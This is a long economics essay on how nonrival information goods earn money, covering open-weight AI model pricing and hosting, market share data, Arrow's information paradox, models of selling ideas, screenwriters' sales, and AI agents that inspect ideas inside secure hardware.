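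The economist David Teece argued in 1986 that when an invention is easy to imitate, the profits tend to go to whoever owns what he called complementary assets, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service. That owner may not be the inventor.

The software company Red Hat first sold copies and later sold a complement to them, technical support. In July 2002, it charged $59.95 for its version of Linux, an operating system that anyone may copy and resell. Hcidesign sold the same system for $16. Red Hat sold far more copies than its cheaper rivals, but eventually decided that this wasn't enough. It began giving one version away and selling annual subscriptions to another. The subscriptions included updates and technical support, and by August 2005 they cost between $349 and $2,499. Customers had a reason to prefer Red Hat, because its engineers knew the system better than those at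 a company that had only copied it.

That advantage fades as other people learn the software, so the company has to keep developing it. Red Hat also started from a system that other people had written, and its income had to cover only its own additions and testing. Its subscriptions therefore don't show that support could have paid for all of Linux.

Live performance stays scarce because each performance happens only once. Quah used opera to explain how a good can be limited in supply and still be nonrival, since a whole audience can enjoy a performance at once. A popular recording can fill a singer's concerts, but this doesn't help a songwriter who never performs. Online cartoonists have tried selling merchandise. One of them, Rosenberg, said he earned five times as much from it as from subscriptions, with a profit of up to $9 an item. Without copyright, however, anyone could print his drawings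 on a T-shirt.

A producer who gives away an information good and sells a complement to it needs the complement to be scarce, and has to own it or supply it better than others can. A computer maker that pays to develop a free program will sell more computers, but so will its competitors, who paid nothing. Developers who publish model weights and sell hosted access run the same risk, because other companies can download the weights and host them too.

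### Public funding, prizes and advance payment

The price of copies can fall to zero without mattering if someone outside the market pays the first-copy cost. The first web server, the software that sends web pages to users, came from Tim Berners-Lee at the physics laboratory CERN in 1991. Another followed from NCSA, an American computing centre. Both were effectively publicly funded and free for anyone to use. The volunteers behind Apache built on the NCSA code, and by 2005 their server had more than 65% of the market. Public money also pays for much other research. The federal government funded almost a third of US research and development when Maurer and Scotchmer studied its funding.

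With a prize, a government can wait to see which projects succeed, but it still has to decide how much the result is worth. In *Prizes and Patents*, Chari, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2009) asked whether it could base that decision on market information, such as sales. They found that prizes can bring about the right amount of innovation without the waste of monopoly pricing, as long as innovators can't manipulate the information. If they can, patents are necessary.

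Download counts are easy to manipulate when copies are cheap. If a government paid $10 for every download of a program that costs ten cents to copy, the producer could make $9.90 on each download it faked. Counting genuine users would be safer, but it wouldn't measure how much each person values the program. Spulber argues more generally in *Prices versus Prizes* that the taxes, administration and lobbying involved in government prizes would waste more than market prices do.

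Customers can also pay before the work exists. Boldrin and Levine suggested that producers could take orders that become binding only if enough people place them. A million buyers could fund the $10 million program by pledging $10.10 each, which also covers the copying, and nobody would lose money if the total fell short. But once copies are freely available, people who pledged nothing can use the program too, so even someone willing to pay $30 has a reason not to pledge and to hope that others pledge enough.

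## Prices and revenue in the market for open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, every competitor can have a copy, like the second seller in Bertrand's theory of price competition. If the theory is right, nobody should be able to charge for the weights themselves, and the price of using the model should fall towards the cost of running it. There is good evidence that many users pay nothing for the weights. It is harder to establish how close prices get to running costs, because those costs depend on how each company runs its servers.

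### Competition among hosts

Any company with enough servers can offer a published model to customers. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a think-tank proposal, argues that competition between hosts such as Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks pushes prices towards the cost of computing. The hosts all start from the same file, so none can charge extra for it. Customers who find every host too expensive can run the model themselves.

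Companies that host open-weight models often owe the developer nothing. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese models and 29% of American ones carry the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, both of which allow commercial use without a fee.

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on a seven-month investigation of American companies' use of Chinese models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One assistant built on these models handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Yet neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. They still have to pay their server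 suppliers for computing.

### The cost of a million tokens

A host's cost depends on what its server costs to run, how many tokens the server produces, and how much of the time customers keep it busy:

cost per million tokens = 1,000,000 × hourly cost ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second × share of time in use)

Suppose a server costs $20 an hour and produces 5,000 tokens a second across all its users. If it is always busy, it produces 18 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost about $1.11. If it is busy only 40% of the time, the same number costs about $2.78.

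Hosts can have different costs for the same model on the same hardware. The server in the example produces 5,000 tokens a second by serving 100 users at 50 tokens a second each. If it served only 20 users at 120 tokens a second each, they would wait less, but it would produce only 2,400 tokens a second, and a million tokens would cost the host $2.31. A host can also save money by running a compressed, less exact version of the model, so two hosts that list the same model may not be selling quite the same thing. Some customers will also pay more for reliability, or for a host that keeps their data in a particular country.

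A host can make a profit if it runs its servers at a lower cost than its rivals do. If its cost per million tokens is $1.11 and the next-best host's is $1.50, it can charge just under $1.50 and keep almost 39 cents. Prices can also stay above cost when hosts run short of processors, since a host that is already full gains nothing by undercutting its rivals. When servers are idle, hosts are under pressure to cut prices because they have already paid for the servers.

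A model's list price determines how many tokens a second a $20 server would have to produce for a host to break even.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Break-even output of a $20 server |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.28 | 19,800 tokens a second |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.87 | 6,400 |
| Mistral Large 4 | $2.10 | 2,600 |
| GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | $4.40 | 1,300 |
| Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI | $15.00 | 370 |

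The prices for V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and K3 come from Fortune (2026), and the V4 Flash price comes from the consultancy Sinolytics. The calculation leaves out input tokens, which also take computing time and are usually charged for separately.

Some of this range reflects the models' size. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it needs a larger and more expensive server than the others. But Moonshot also had no competition when it set K3's price. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, notes that the weights had not yet been released when the model launched in July 2026, so nobody else could host it. The lowest prices aren't a reliable guide to cost either. The House committees found that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, so some may be selling below cost.

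### Open and closed prices

A million output tokens from Anthropic's closed model Fable cost $50 in July 2026, according to Fortune, or 57 times the price of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Sinolytics found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at $25, cost 89 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash. The House report puts the price gap between American and Chinese models at up to 30 times, but Uren (2026) points out that the committees didn't calculate what it costs a company to run an open model itself. The ratios differ mainly because they come from different pairs of models, and the largest are between an expensive leading model and a small, cheap one.

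Prices per token can also be misleading, because some models use many more tokens than others to do the same task. Taboga therefore looked at the cost of running each model on the same tests, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $25.00 | $3,753 |
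| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $6.00 | $640 |

K3 produced about 130 million output tokens in the tests, roughly twice the median for other models. Fable's price per token was 3.3 times K3's, but running the tests on Fable cost only 2.3 times as much. Grok 4.5, a closed model, was cheaper than GLM-5.2, an open one. A developer that keeps its weights private may still have to charge a low price if customers have other models that are about as good.

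### How much people use open models

OpenRouter is a marketplace that sends customers' requests to many models and hosts. Because it publishes usage data, it has become the main source on how the market is divided. Taboga used its data to estimate the market share of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All tokens | Closed models from the four US companies | Their share |
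|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

Use of these closed models grew almost fortyfold in eighteen months. Their share still fell, because use of all other models grew more than two hundredfold. Nearly all of the fall came in the first half of 2026.

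Chinese models account for much of the change. Park, on the news site Forkast, cites CNBC's finding that their share of companies' tokens on OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in the first half of 2025 to at least 30% in every week from 8 February 2026, with a peak of 46%. Fortune reported that the share among US companies reached 57% in one week in July. In October, OpenRouter's three most popular models were all Chinese, according to the Reuters report *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, published in The Straits Times.

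OpenRouter's figures exclude requests to models that companies run on their own servers, so Airbnb could handle any number of conversations with Qwen without affecting them. The House committees warned that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. But the figures also exclude purchases made directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, including subscriptions to their chatbots and coding tools. And because OpenRouter makes it easy to switch models, it probably attracts customers who care a lot about price. Its shares therefore describe its own customers' usage well but may be a poor guide to the rest of the market.

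Ramp, an expense-management company, found that 6.1% of the businesses that spent money on AI in July 2026 paid for a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5% in January (Fortune, 2026). This measure leaves out companies that host models on servers they already have, and it counts small and large customers equally. Still, it suggests that most businesses that buy AI don't pay for open models this way.

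Counting tokens also gives a lot of weight to cheap and free models. According to Sinolytics, free offers of Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra drove a jump of about 150% in OpenRouter's weekly tokens. A company that charges more can lose most of the tokens and still keep most of the revenue. In mid-2025, closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, and open ones cost $0.23. At those prices, closed models with 23% of the tokens would bring in about 71% of the revenue. This is only an illustration, because prices have changed since then.

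The House committees' case studies show how heavily companies can rely on open models. DoorDash told the committees that it had put 25 families of Chinese models into serious use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The committees chose the three companies they studied for their use of Chinese models and called them "illustrative, not exhaustive", so the cases can't show how common such reliance is.

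### What investors expected

Share prices give some idea of who investors thought would lose money when a strong open model appeared. Taboga compared share price changes around two such releases, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. For R1, he measured from the close of trading on 24 January to the close on 27 January, several days after the release, because investors reacted late. For K3, released on 16 July, he measured from the close on 15 July to the close on 17 July.

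| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | no figure | −35.1% |

The overall falls were almost the same, but different companies did worst. Taboga's explanation is that investors took R1 as news about costs. A million output tokens from R1 cost $2.19, compared with $60 from OpenAI's o1-preview, and DeepSeek said it had trained the model R1 was built on for about $5.6 million. If strong models needed so little computing, developers would buy fewer chips. (Later analysts doubted some of DeepSeek's figures, which it had mostly reported itself.)

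Moonshot's K3 wasn't especially cheap, so its release mattered mainly as a sign of stronger competition. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open model until then, and Zhipu and MiniMax were both selling much the same product as Moonshot. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish strong open models, but they have large businesses in other areas, and their shares barely fell or even rose.

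This fits the theory that a new copy or close substitute should hurt sellers who have little else to sell, but the evidence is thin. Both periods overlapped with earnings season, and the K3 period also coincided with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga didn't try to separate these effects or claim to have shown what caused the falls. There are also no January 2025 figures for Zhipu or MiniMax, so nobody can tell whether R1 would have hit them as hard.

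Investors' fears about demand for chips proved wrong, at least over the following year. Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same months a year later. Cheaper tokens led people to use many more of them, and newer kinds of model needed more tokens per task.

### Why developers publish weights

Developers of open-weight models spend hundreds of millions of dollars on them and "get paid nothing directly in return", according to the Hindustan Times' *China’s Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley* (2025). Many hope to sell other products or services to the models' users, as Google does with Android.

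The most obvious way for developers of open-weight models to earn money is to sell hosted access. Moonshot, which publishes its models, had annual recurring revenue of about $300 million in June 2026. Its own service gets the newest model first and is run by the staff who know it best. But Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within days of launching K3 because it lacked computing capacity. Once a model's weights are published, other hosts with spare servers can serve the customers its developer turns away.

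Some developers now use licences to collect money from other companies that profit from their models. According to the House committees, new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Mistral's licence requires the same of companies that host Large 4. Such terms matter only if the developer can find out who is using the model and enforce the licence. The public learned that Composer 2 was built on Kimi only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

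Cloud companies can profit from a free model even if customers don't buy access to it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Alibaba charges companies to host and run Qwen on its cloud. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the Chinese strategy as giving away a model's weights to "sell the stack around it". Nvidia has a similar reason to publish its Nemotron models, because it can profit whichever company hosts them, as long as that company buys Nvidia's chips to run them.

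Chinese developers also get help from the state. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee list state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing among the forms of support, and say the release of open models is intended to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. Public money can pay the first-copy cost, as it did for the early web servers, and cover losses on hosting. Low prices may also result from good engineering or commercial strategy, and Taboga warns that the available information makes it hard to separate these from state support.

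Developers can also choose how open to be. Xu and colleagues modeled this choice over two periods. A developer sets a fee and a level of openness, and another company, such as the maker of a programming tool, adapts the AI model for its own customers. In the second period, a rival model arrives. Openness makes the developer's model easier to adapt, but some of what the developer publishes also makes the rival's model easier to adopt. The company also learns to use its existing model better, and may lose some of that knowledge if it switches.

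The developer's best strategy depends on how much the company learns:

- If it learns little, keeping it would cost too much. The developer publishes everything, charges a high fee, and lets the customer leave when the rival arrives.
- If it learns more, the developer keeps the high fee but publishes less, to make leaving harder.
- If it learns a great deal, the developer charges a low fee and publishes more again, because the experience that the customer builds up will be enough to keep it.

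DoorDash told the House committees that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately, so this kind of learning seems to vary a lot within a single company. But the theory is less useful for weights under a licence like MIT's. In the theory, the developer can charge a fee even when it publishes everything, which is realistic if the developer controls the hosting, but not if anyone can run the model for free.

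Some developers release the weights of one model and keep a better model closed, which is a form of versioning. OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models but not of its leading ones. Meta made its Llama models widely available until 2025. It then launched Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights, but released the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer.

### Why closed models still cost more

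Closed developers usually have the best models, and customers will pay more for them on difficult work. Kimi K3 came third in the Artificial Analysis ranking at its release, behind two closed models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released a few days later, overtook it. DoorDash's chief technology officer said the company gives Kimi "lower-level work", which suggests that companies use cheap models where they are good enough and pay more for the rest. Customers of a closed developer that stays ahead are paying to get better models sooner, and the developer has to keep paying for new models to keep its lead.

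Most customers also buy a service that includes more than a model. A coding tool such as Anthropic's Claude Code calls the model repeatedly, lets it run programs, manages its input and deals with errors. A rival that downloads an open model's weights gets neither this software nor the servers needed to run the model at a good speed. When K3 came out, it produced only 33 tokens a second for a user, compared with 73 for Fable.

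Taboga adds that banks, hospitals and governments need a supplier they can hold legally responsible, and that downloading a model doesn't give them one. This is a good argument against running a model without support, but a weaker one against open models in general, because customers can buy them from a large cloud company under an ordinary contract.

Switching costs are harder to judge. In mid-2025, closed models still handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, even though open models offered about 90% of their performance at about an eighth of the price. (Taboga writes "around six times", but his prices of $1.86 and $0.23 differ by a factor of eight.) He sees the closed models' large share as evidence of switching costs. But OpenRouter makes it unusually easy to change models, so customers there may instead have valued the last 10% of performance, or not yet trusted the alternatives. The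 closed models' share has since fallen, which shows that many of those customers could move. One startup, Lindy, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

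## Arrow's information paradox

In Boldrin and Levine's model, people bid for the first copy of a song knowing how much it will earn. Someone who wants to buy a formula, a business plan or an idea for a film usually can't know how much it will earn without seeing it. Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that this makes information hard to sell, even to a buyer who needs it and could afford it.

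### Why markets produce too little information

Arrow asked more broadly whether competitive markets invest enough in invention, by which he meant any production of knowledge. He gave three reasons to think they don't.

One is indivisibility, which Romer's replication argument later relied on. A firm needs to learn a production method only once, however much it produces, so a price low enough for every firm to use the method would leave nothing to pay for the research.

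Arrow also discusses inappropriability, meaning that a discoverer can't collect all the value other people get from a discovery. Suppose someone finds that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that purpose benefits. The finding also benefits a second inventor who reads the result and tests similar metals, and the people who use whatever she finds. Arrow thought patent laws would have to be "unimaginably complex and subtle" to make all of them pay their share.

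The third is uncertainty. Nobody can fully predict what research will find, so paying for it is always risky. If firms could insure themselves against failure, they might take on more projects, but they would have less reason to make those projects succeed. Fire insurers face a similar problem, and won't insure a building for more than it is worth because the owner might burn it down. Large companies can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow considered this an imperfect solution.

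Arrow expected the shortage to be worst in basic research, whose results are useful mainly for further research. A firm can usually profit from such results only by keeping them from other firms, which slows everyone's research. He concluded that governments and other bodies that don't depend on profit would have to pay for much of this work, as they already did.

The paradox, which Arrow raises in his discussion of demand, is that a buyer doesn't know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then "he has in effect acquired it without cost". Complete property rights would solve this, because someone who had read about an invention would still need permission to use it. But Arrow thought property rights could be "only a partial barrier". Using information in production reveals some of it, and employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. It is also hard to define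 an item of information precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones.

### Selling an idea worth $1 million

Suppose an inventor has found a cheaper way to make a product. The process would be worth $1 million to a manufacturer. The inventor could earn $200,000 from it on his own, but nothing if the manufacturer used it too. If both knew all this, they could split the $800,000 gain from a sale equally. The manufacturer would pay $600,000 for the process and come out $400,000 ahead.

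Before the inventor explains the process, he can threaten to keep it to himself, but the threat is weak because the manufacturer doesn't know what it would be missing. Suppose only one in ten people who claim to have a useful idea actually has one. An unseen idea is then worth $100,000 on average, but this inventor won't sell for less than $200,000. Only people with worthless ideas would accept $100,000, so the manufacturer shouldn't offer even that.

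If the inventor explains the process first, the manufacturer learns it is worth $1 million. But the inventor can't take the explanation back, so he has lost his main threat, which was to withhold it, and the manufacturer can now use the process without paying.

| | Inventor gets | Manufacturer gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor keeps the idea secret | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Inventor explains it and the manufacturer doesn't pay | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
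| Manufacturer can judge the idea before having it | $600,000 | $400,000 | $1 million |

Once the inventor has explained the process, none of its value is wasted, even if he gets nothing. Arrow likewise noted that the difficulty of charging for information is an advantage when spreading information that already exists. The harm arises before he explains it, because an inventor who expects the manufacturer not to pay will keep the process secret or won't spend years developing it.

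The inventor and the manufacturer could try to agree in advance that the manufacturer will pay $600,000 if the process turns out to be worth $1 million. But after hearing the explanation, the manufacturer could claim that its own engineers had already thought of the process, or that the inventor had told it very little. *The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002) traces the difficulty to this kind of dispute, because a court often can't establish where an idea came from or how much of it the seller passed on.

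Sales that never happen are hard to count. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, which found that many relationships with investors never formed and suggested that founders may have feared imitation.

### Patents, confidentiality agreements and reputation

An inventor with a patent can describe the process to anyone and still charge for its use, as long as the patent covers it and the inventor can afford to enforce it. But getting a patent involves publishing details that also help imitators. *Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) models this trade-off when the law gives only limited protection. In the model, rivals don't imitate small inventions, and inventors protect large ones mainly through secrecy. Inventors may therefore be least willing to describe the ideas that most need a buyer's money.

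A non-disclosure agreement is a contract in which the buyer promises, before hearing the idea, not to use it or pass it on without permission. If the manufacturer breaks the agreement, the inventor has to find out, prove it and pay for a lawsuit. If the inventor had a 30% chance of winning $600,000 in damages and the case would cost him $250,000, he would lose $70,000 on average by suing, so the manufacturer would have little reason to fear a lawsuit.

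Buyers also have good reasons not to sign. A manufacturer already working on the same problem could be sued for using its own research. Stephenson and colleagues compare signing to overpaying, because the buyer takes on a legal risk in return for information that may be worthless.

A buyer that wants to see more ideas in future may pay to keep its reputation. Suppose the manufacturer buys one idea like this every year and gains $400,000 each time. At an interest rate of 10%, its future purchases are worth $4 million today. Refusing to pay for this idea would save it $600,000, so paying is better if inventors would otherwise stop coming to it.

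However, other inventors may never hear about the theft, or may believe the manufacturer's claim that it already had the idea. In this example, the manufacturer has a reason to pay only if the theft has at least a 15% chance of ruining its reputation (0.15 × $4 million = $600,000). Reputation also gives the least protection to the most valuable ideas. If an idea were worth $10 million and the fair price were $6 million, the manufacturer would gain by stealing it even if everyone found out.

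### Revealing part of an idea

An inventor can also reveal part of an idea and sell the rest. In Anton and Yao's 2002 model, two firms compete to develop a new product, and the inventor's knowledge makes success more likely. Suppose each firm has a 20% chance of success without that knowledge and a 60% chance with all of it. A firm earns $10 million if it is the only one to succeed, but if both succeed, competition leaves them with nothing.

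The inventor tells both firms enough to raise their chances to 40%, then offers the rest to one of them. The firm that gets it can expect to earn

0.6 × (1 − 0.4) × $10 million = $3.6 million,

and the other can expect 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) × $10 million = $1.6 million. Each firm is therefore willing to bid up to the difference, $2 million. If they had simply believed the inventor when he said how much he knew, they would have bid up to $4 million. In general, if his full knowledge gives a chance of θ and he has revealed enough for a chance of r, the highest bid is (θ − r) × $10 million. Every percentage point he gives away costs him $100,000.

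The firms still need a reason to believe that the seller has kept something back, because a bluffer could reveal everything he knows and claim to have more. Anton and Yao propose that the seller put up some of his own money as a bond. The contract pays him well if the buyer is the only firm to succeed, but he can lose the bond if the buyer earns nothing. A seller with useful knowledge in reserve can make the buyer more likely to succeed, so this contract is worth more to him than to a bluffer. In practice, the bond could be a low salary combined with stock options, or the seller's own small company.

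A seller who can only put up a smaller bond has to reveal more to convince the firms, which leaves him with less to sell. An inventor who spends everything he has on developing an idea may therefore get a lower price for it than one who stops earlier and keeps some money.

Some goods can be tried out without revealing how they work. Anton and Yao mention prototypes at trade shows, which visitors can watch but not take apart. AI developers can do this more easily than most inventors because customers can test a model through hosted access without getting its weights, although its answers do reveal some information.

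### Threatening to tell a rival

An inventor who has fully explained an invention to a buyer can still threaten to tell the buyer's competitor. Anton and Yao (1994), in *Expropriation and Inventions*, studied an inventor with little money whose invention is valuable, easy to imitate and legally unprotected. They found that the inventor can expect to get a sizable share of the invention's market value by revealing it first and negotiating afterwards.

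Suppose the manufacturer earns $1 million from the process if no other firm uses it, but only $300,000 if a rival does too, and that the rival would pay the inventor $150,000 for it. If the manufacturer refuses to pay and the inventor goes to the rival, the manufacturer loses $700,000. It would do better to offer him slightly more than $150,000, payable only if no other firm gets the process. Without that condition, he could take the money and still sell to the rival. Anton and Yao later described the inventor's threat to go to the rival as "blackmail", and it works even though the manufacturer already knows the process.

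The inventor gets less than the $600,000 he could have had if the manufacturer had been able to judge the idea without learning it. He also needs a rival that can use the process and is willing to pay for it, so he has nobody to tell if the manufacturer has no competitors. If two users would compete away all their profits, as in Bertrand's model, the rival would offer nothing and the manufacturer could buy the inventor's silence for very little.

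### How screenwriters sell their ideas

Hollywood offers a good test of some of this reasoning because screenwriters can sell a film idea at two stages. They can pitch a storyline and, if someone buys it, get paid to write the script, or they can write the whole script before looking for a buyer. Luo's *When to Sell Your Idea* (2011) compared the two using 1,638 original film ideas sold between 1998 and 2003.

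A pitch takes the writer little work, but it is easier to steal than a finished script because copyright doesn't protect an idea described only aloud. A script contains specific characters, scenes and dialogue, which copyright protects better. Luo also points out that a rival studio can turn a script into a film sooner than it can a storyline, which strengthens the writer's threat to take the script elsewhere. This advantage is similar to the one in Anton and Yao's 1994 model.

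A studio also risks being sued by the writer if it hears an idea, turns it down and later makes a similar film. Film companies therefore routinely return unsolicited scripts unopened, and toy companies do the same with designs. Some writers sign away their right to confidentiality to have their ideas heard.

In Luo's model, studios will read a complete script from anyone, because a writer who has done that much unpaid work probably believes in the idea, but they will listen to pitches only from writers with a good enough record. So unproven writers have to write a full script or give up. Writers who can get meetings write up their best ideas in full and pitch the rest. The better their record, the more ideas they think are worth writing up. The share of scripts among sales should therefore be high for beginners, lower for writers with some experience and high again for the most successful.

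The sales followed this pattern when Luo measured writers' records by how many of their films major studios had released in the previous five years.

| Films released in the previous five years | Estimated chance that a sale was a complete script |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| One | 42% |
| Two | 37% |
| Three | 63% |
| Four or more | 74% |

The quality of the films also fits the model. For writers with at least two films, films that began as complete scripts earned at least 60% more at the US box office than those that began as pitches, other things being equal. They also reached cinemas at least 13 months sooner, even after Luo allowed for the time it takes to write a script.

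The study is better evidence about access to buyers than about theft. Its data include only ideas that sold, so they can't show how many writers studios turned away or how often studios stole ideas. Successful writers might prefer to finish their scripts because a script shows more clearly how good the idea is. But the model predicts that if every writer could get a meeting, the share of scripts would rise steadily with experience. The fall from 59% to 37% is hard to explain without some barrier for beginners.

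Stronger legal protection against idea theft helps writers who can already get meetings, but it also makes meetings riskier for studios, which may then refuse to see beginners.

### Software that inspects and then forgets

A person who reads an idea can't choose to forget it, but a computer program can delete what it has read. Stephenson and colleagues use this to design a sale in which neither side has to trust the other:

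1. The inventor and the buyer each appoint an AI agent, a program that acts for them. Both agents run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner isn't meant to be able to read.
2. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the inventor gives his agent the idea.
3. The inventor's agent shows the idea to the buyer's agent, and they bargain over a price.
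4. If both accept, the system releases the idea to the buyer and the money to the inventor. If either refuses, it deletes everything.

If the idea is worth ω to the buyer and the inventor could earn a fraction α of that by himself, the agents agree on a price of

P = ω(1 + α)/2.

In the manufacturing example, ω is $1 million and α is 0.2, so the price is $600,000, the same as if the manufacturer could judge the idea without having it.

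Stephenson and colleagues considered using cryptographic methods to let a seller prove selected facts about an idea without revealing the rest. The buyer would have to know which facts to ask about. In their example, a buyer gets proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds and uses very little petrol, pays for what sounds like a forklift, and receives an elephant. Such proofs can also reveal too much. During the Second World War, just knowing that someone had achieved a nuclear chain reaction would have helped a rival programme.

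The design depends on the hardware staying secure. To make theft harder, the inventor can split a secret among several providers of secure hardware, so that a minimum number of them would have to work together to steal it. If k providers are needed, the secret is worth ω, the chance of getting caught is q and each provider would lose C if caught, stealing doesn't pay as long as

(1 − q)ω/k ≤ qC.

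With five providers, of which three would have to cooperate, Stephenson and colleagues put q at 4.4% and C at $7.5 billion. On these figures, the system can protect a secret worth up to about $1 billion. They call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the result depends heavily on them. For C, they assume that getting caught would destroy a provider's entire secure-computing business. If it destroyed only a tenth, the limit would fall to about $100 million, less than many frontier AI models cost to train.

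The agents also have to judge ideas well. Suppose ideas are worth between $0 and $1 million, and the buyer's agent aims to pay the inventor 60% of an idea's value but makes random errors in both directions. Without a spending limit, the buyer expects to lose money overall once the errors can reach $400,000. If the agent can't spend more than $600,000, the buyer can tolerate errors of up to $600,000.

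Stephenson and colleagues conclude that simple limits like this preserve most of the benefit, but that seems too optimistic. In their calculation, the inventor's agent refuses any offer below its full share, so half of all sales fail however small the errors are. It would lose far fewer sales if it accepted any offer above what the inventor could earn alone ($200,000 in the manufacturing example). The paper is purely theoretical, so it provides no evidence about whether real AI agents could value an invention.

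Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, tested that part in a simulated market called the Information Bazaar. A buyer's agent posts a question and a budget. Sellers' agents reply with passages from documents, each with a price. The buyer's agent reads the passages in full, buys the ones it wants and forgets the rest. It then writes an answer using only what it bought.

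The market sold passages from 725 research papers about language models, and the buyers' agents had 110 questions to answer. The researchers had chosen the best of the questions that the language model Llama 2 generated. Each came from a particular passage, so they knew which passage the agent should buy. They compared agents that could read the passages with agents that saw only the titles of the papers and sections.

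| Change when the agent could read first | Llama 2 (70B) | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought only the right passage | +18.3% | +17.2% | +4.8% |
| Bought the right passage and others | −13.1% | +1.4% | +3.8% |
| Bought only other passages | −6.7% | −14.8% | −3.5% |
| Bought nothing | +3.6% | −6.9% | −6.7% |

Reading passages before buying them helped all three models. GPT-4 mostly stopped buying the wrong passages, while much of Llama 2's improvement came from no longer buying unnecessary ones alongside the right one. GPT-4, acting as the judge, also rated Llama 2's answers higher for the same money when Llama 2 could read first. When it couldn't, its answers stopped improving once it had spent about $50. In a check of 50 judgements, GPT-4 agreed with two human judges about as often as they agreed with each other.

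GPT-3.5 also sometimes bought two versions of the same information, but did so less often when the researchers told it to imagine a debate between someone who wanted the best information and someone who wanted to save money. The order of the passages influenced all three models' choices. These models date from 2023, so their mistakes are a poor guide to how current models would behave.

The researchers assumed that agents would forget what they didn't buy, and could enforce this because they controlled the whole market. In a real market, buyers would have an obvious reason to run agents that kept a copy. Sellers would need some guarantee against this, which Stephenson and colleagues' secure hardware could provide. The two proposals complement each other, but neither paper reports a test of them together.

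*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) points out that an agent may misjudge the value of information even after reading all of it, because the agent can lack related information that its owner has. For example, a company's agent might buy a list of suppliers without knowing that the company already has most of the names. The paper proposes a "recursive inspection protocol" to deal with this and includes a working version of a recursive information market.

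Both designs protect the seller only until the sale. Arrow noted that a single buyer can then end the seller's monopoly by copying the information. After paying $600,000 for the process, the manufacturer could sell it to someone else the next day.

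## Exclusion by law

Having a copy of a nonrival good doesn't stop anyone else from having one, so a holder who wants to exclude others needs another way to do it. One way is the law, which can forbid people to copy or use something even when doing so costs them nothing.

Five kinds of legal protection could apply to model weights. The table gives the main rules in the United States, where most of the cases below arose.

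| | What it forbids | Whom it binds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Copying, distributing or adapting a work without permission | Everyone | The author's life plus 70 years. For employees' work, 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first |
| Patent | Making, using, selling or importing an invention | Everyone, including people who invent the same thing independently | 20 years from the application |
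| Trade secret | Acquiring, using or revealing a secret improperly | People who take the secret, and people who know or should know that someone took it | As long as the secret lasts |
| Contract | Whatever the parties agree to forbid | The parties | As long as the parties agree |
| Ban on breaking technical locks | Getting past a lock on a copyrighted work, or selling tools for doing so | Everyone | As long as the work's copyright |

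Who a rule applies to matters most after a file has leaked, because the people who have it by then may never have dealt with its developer.

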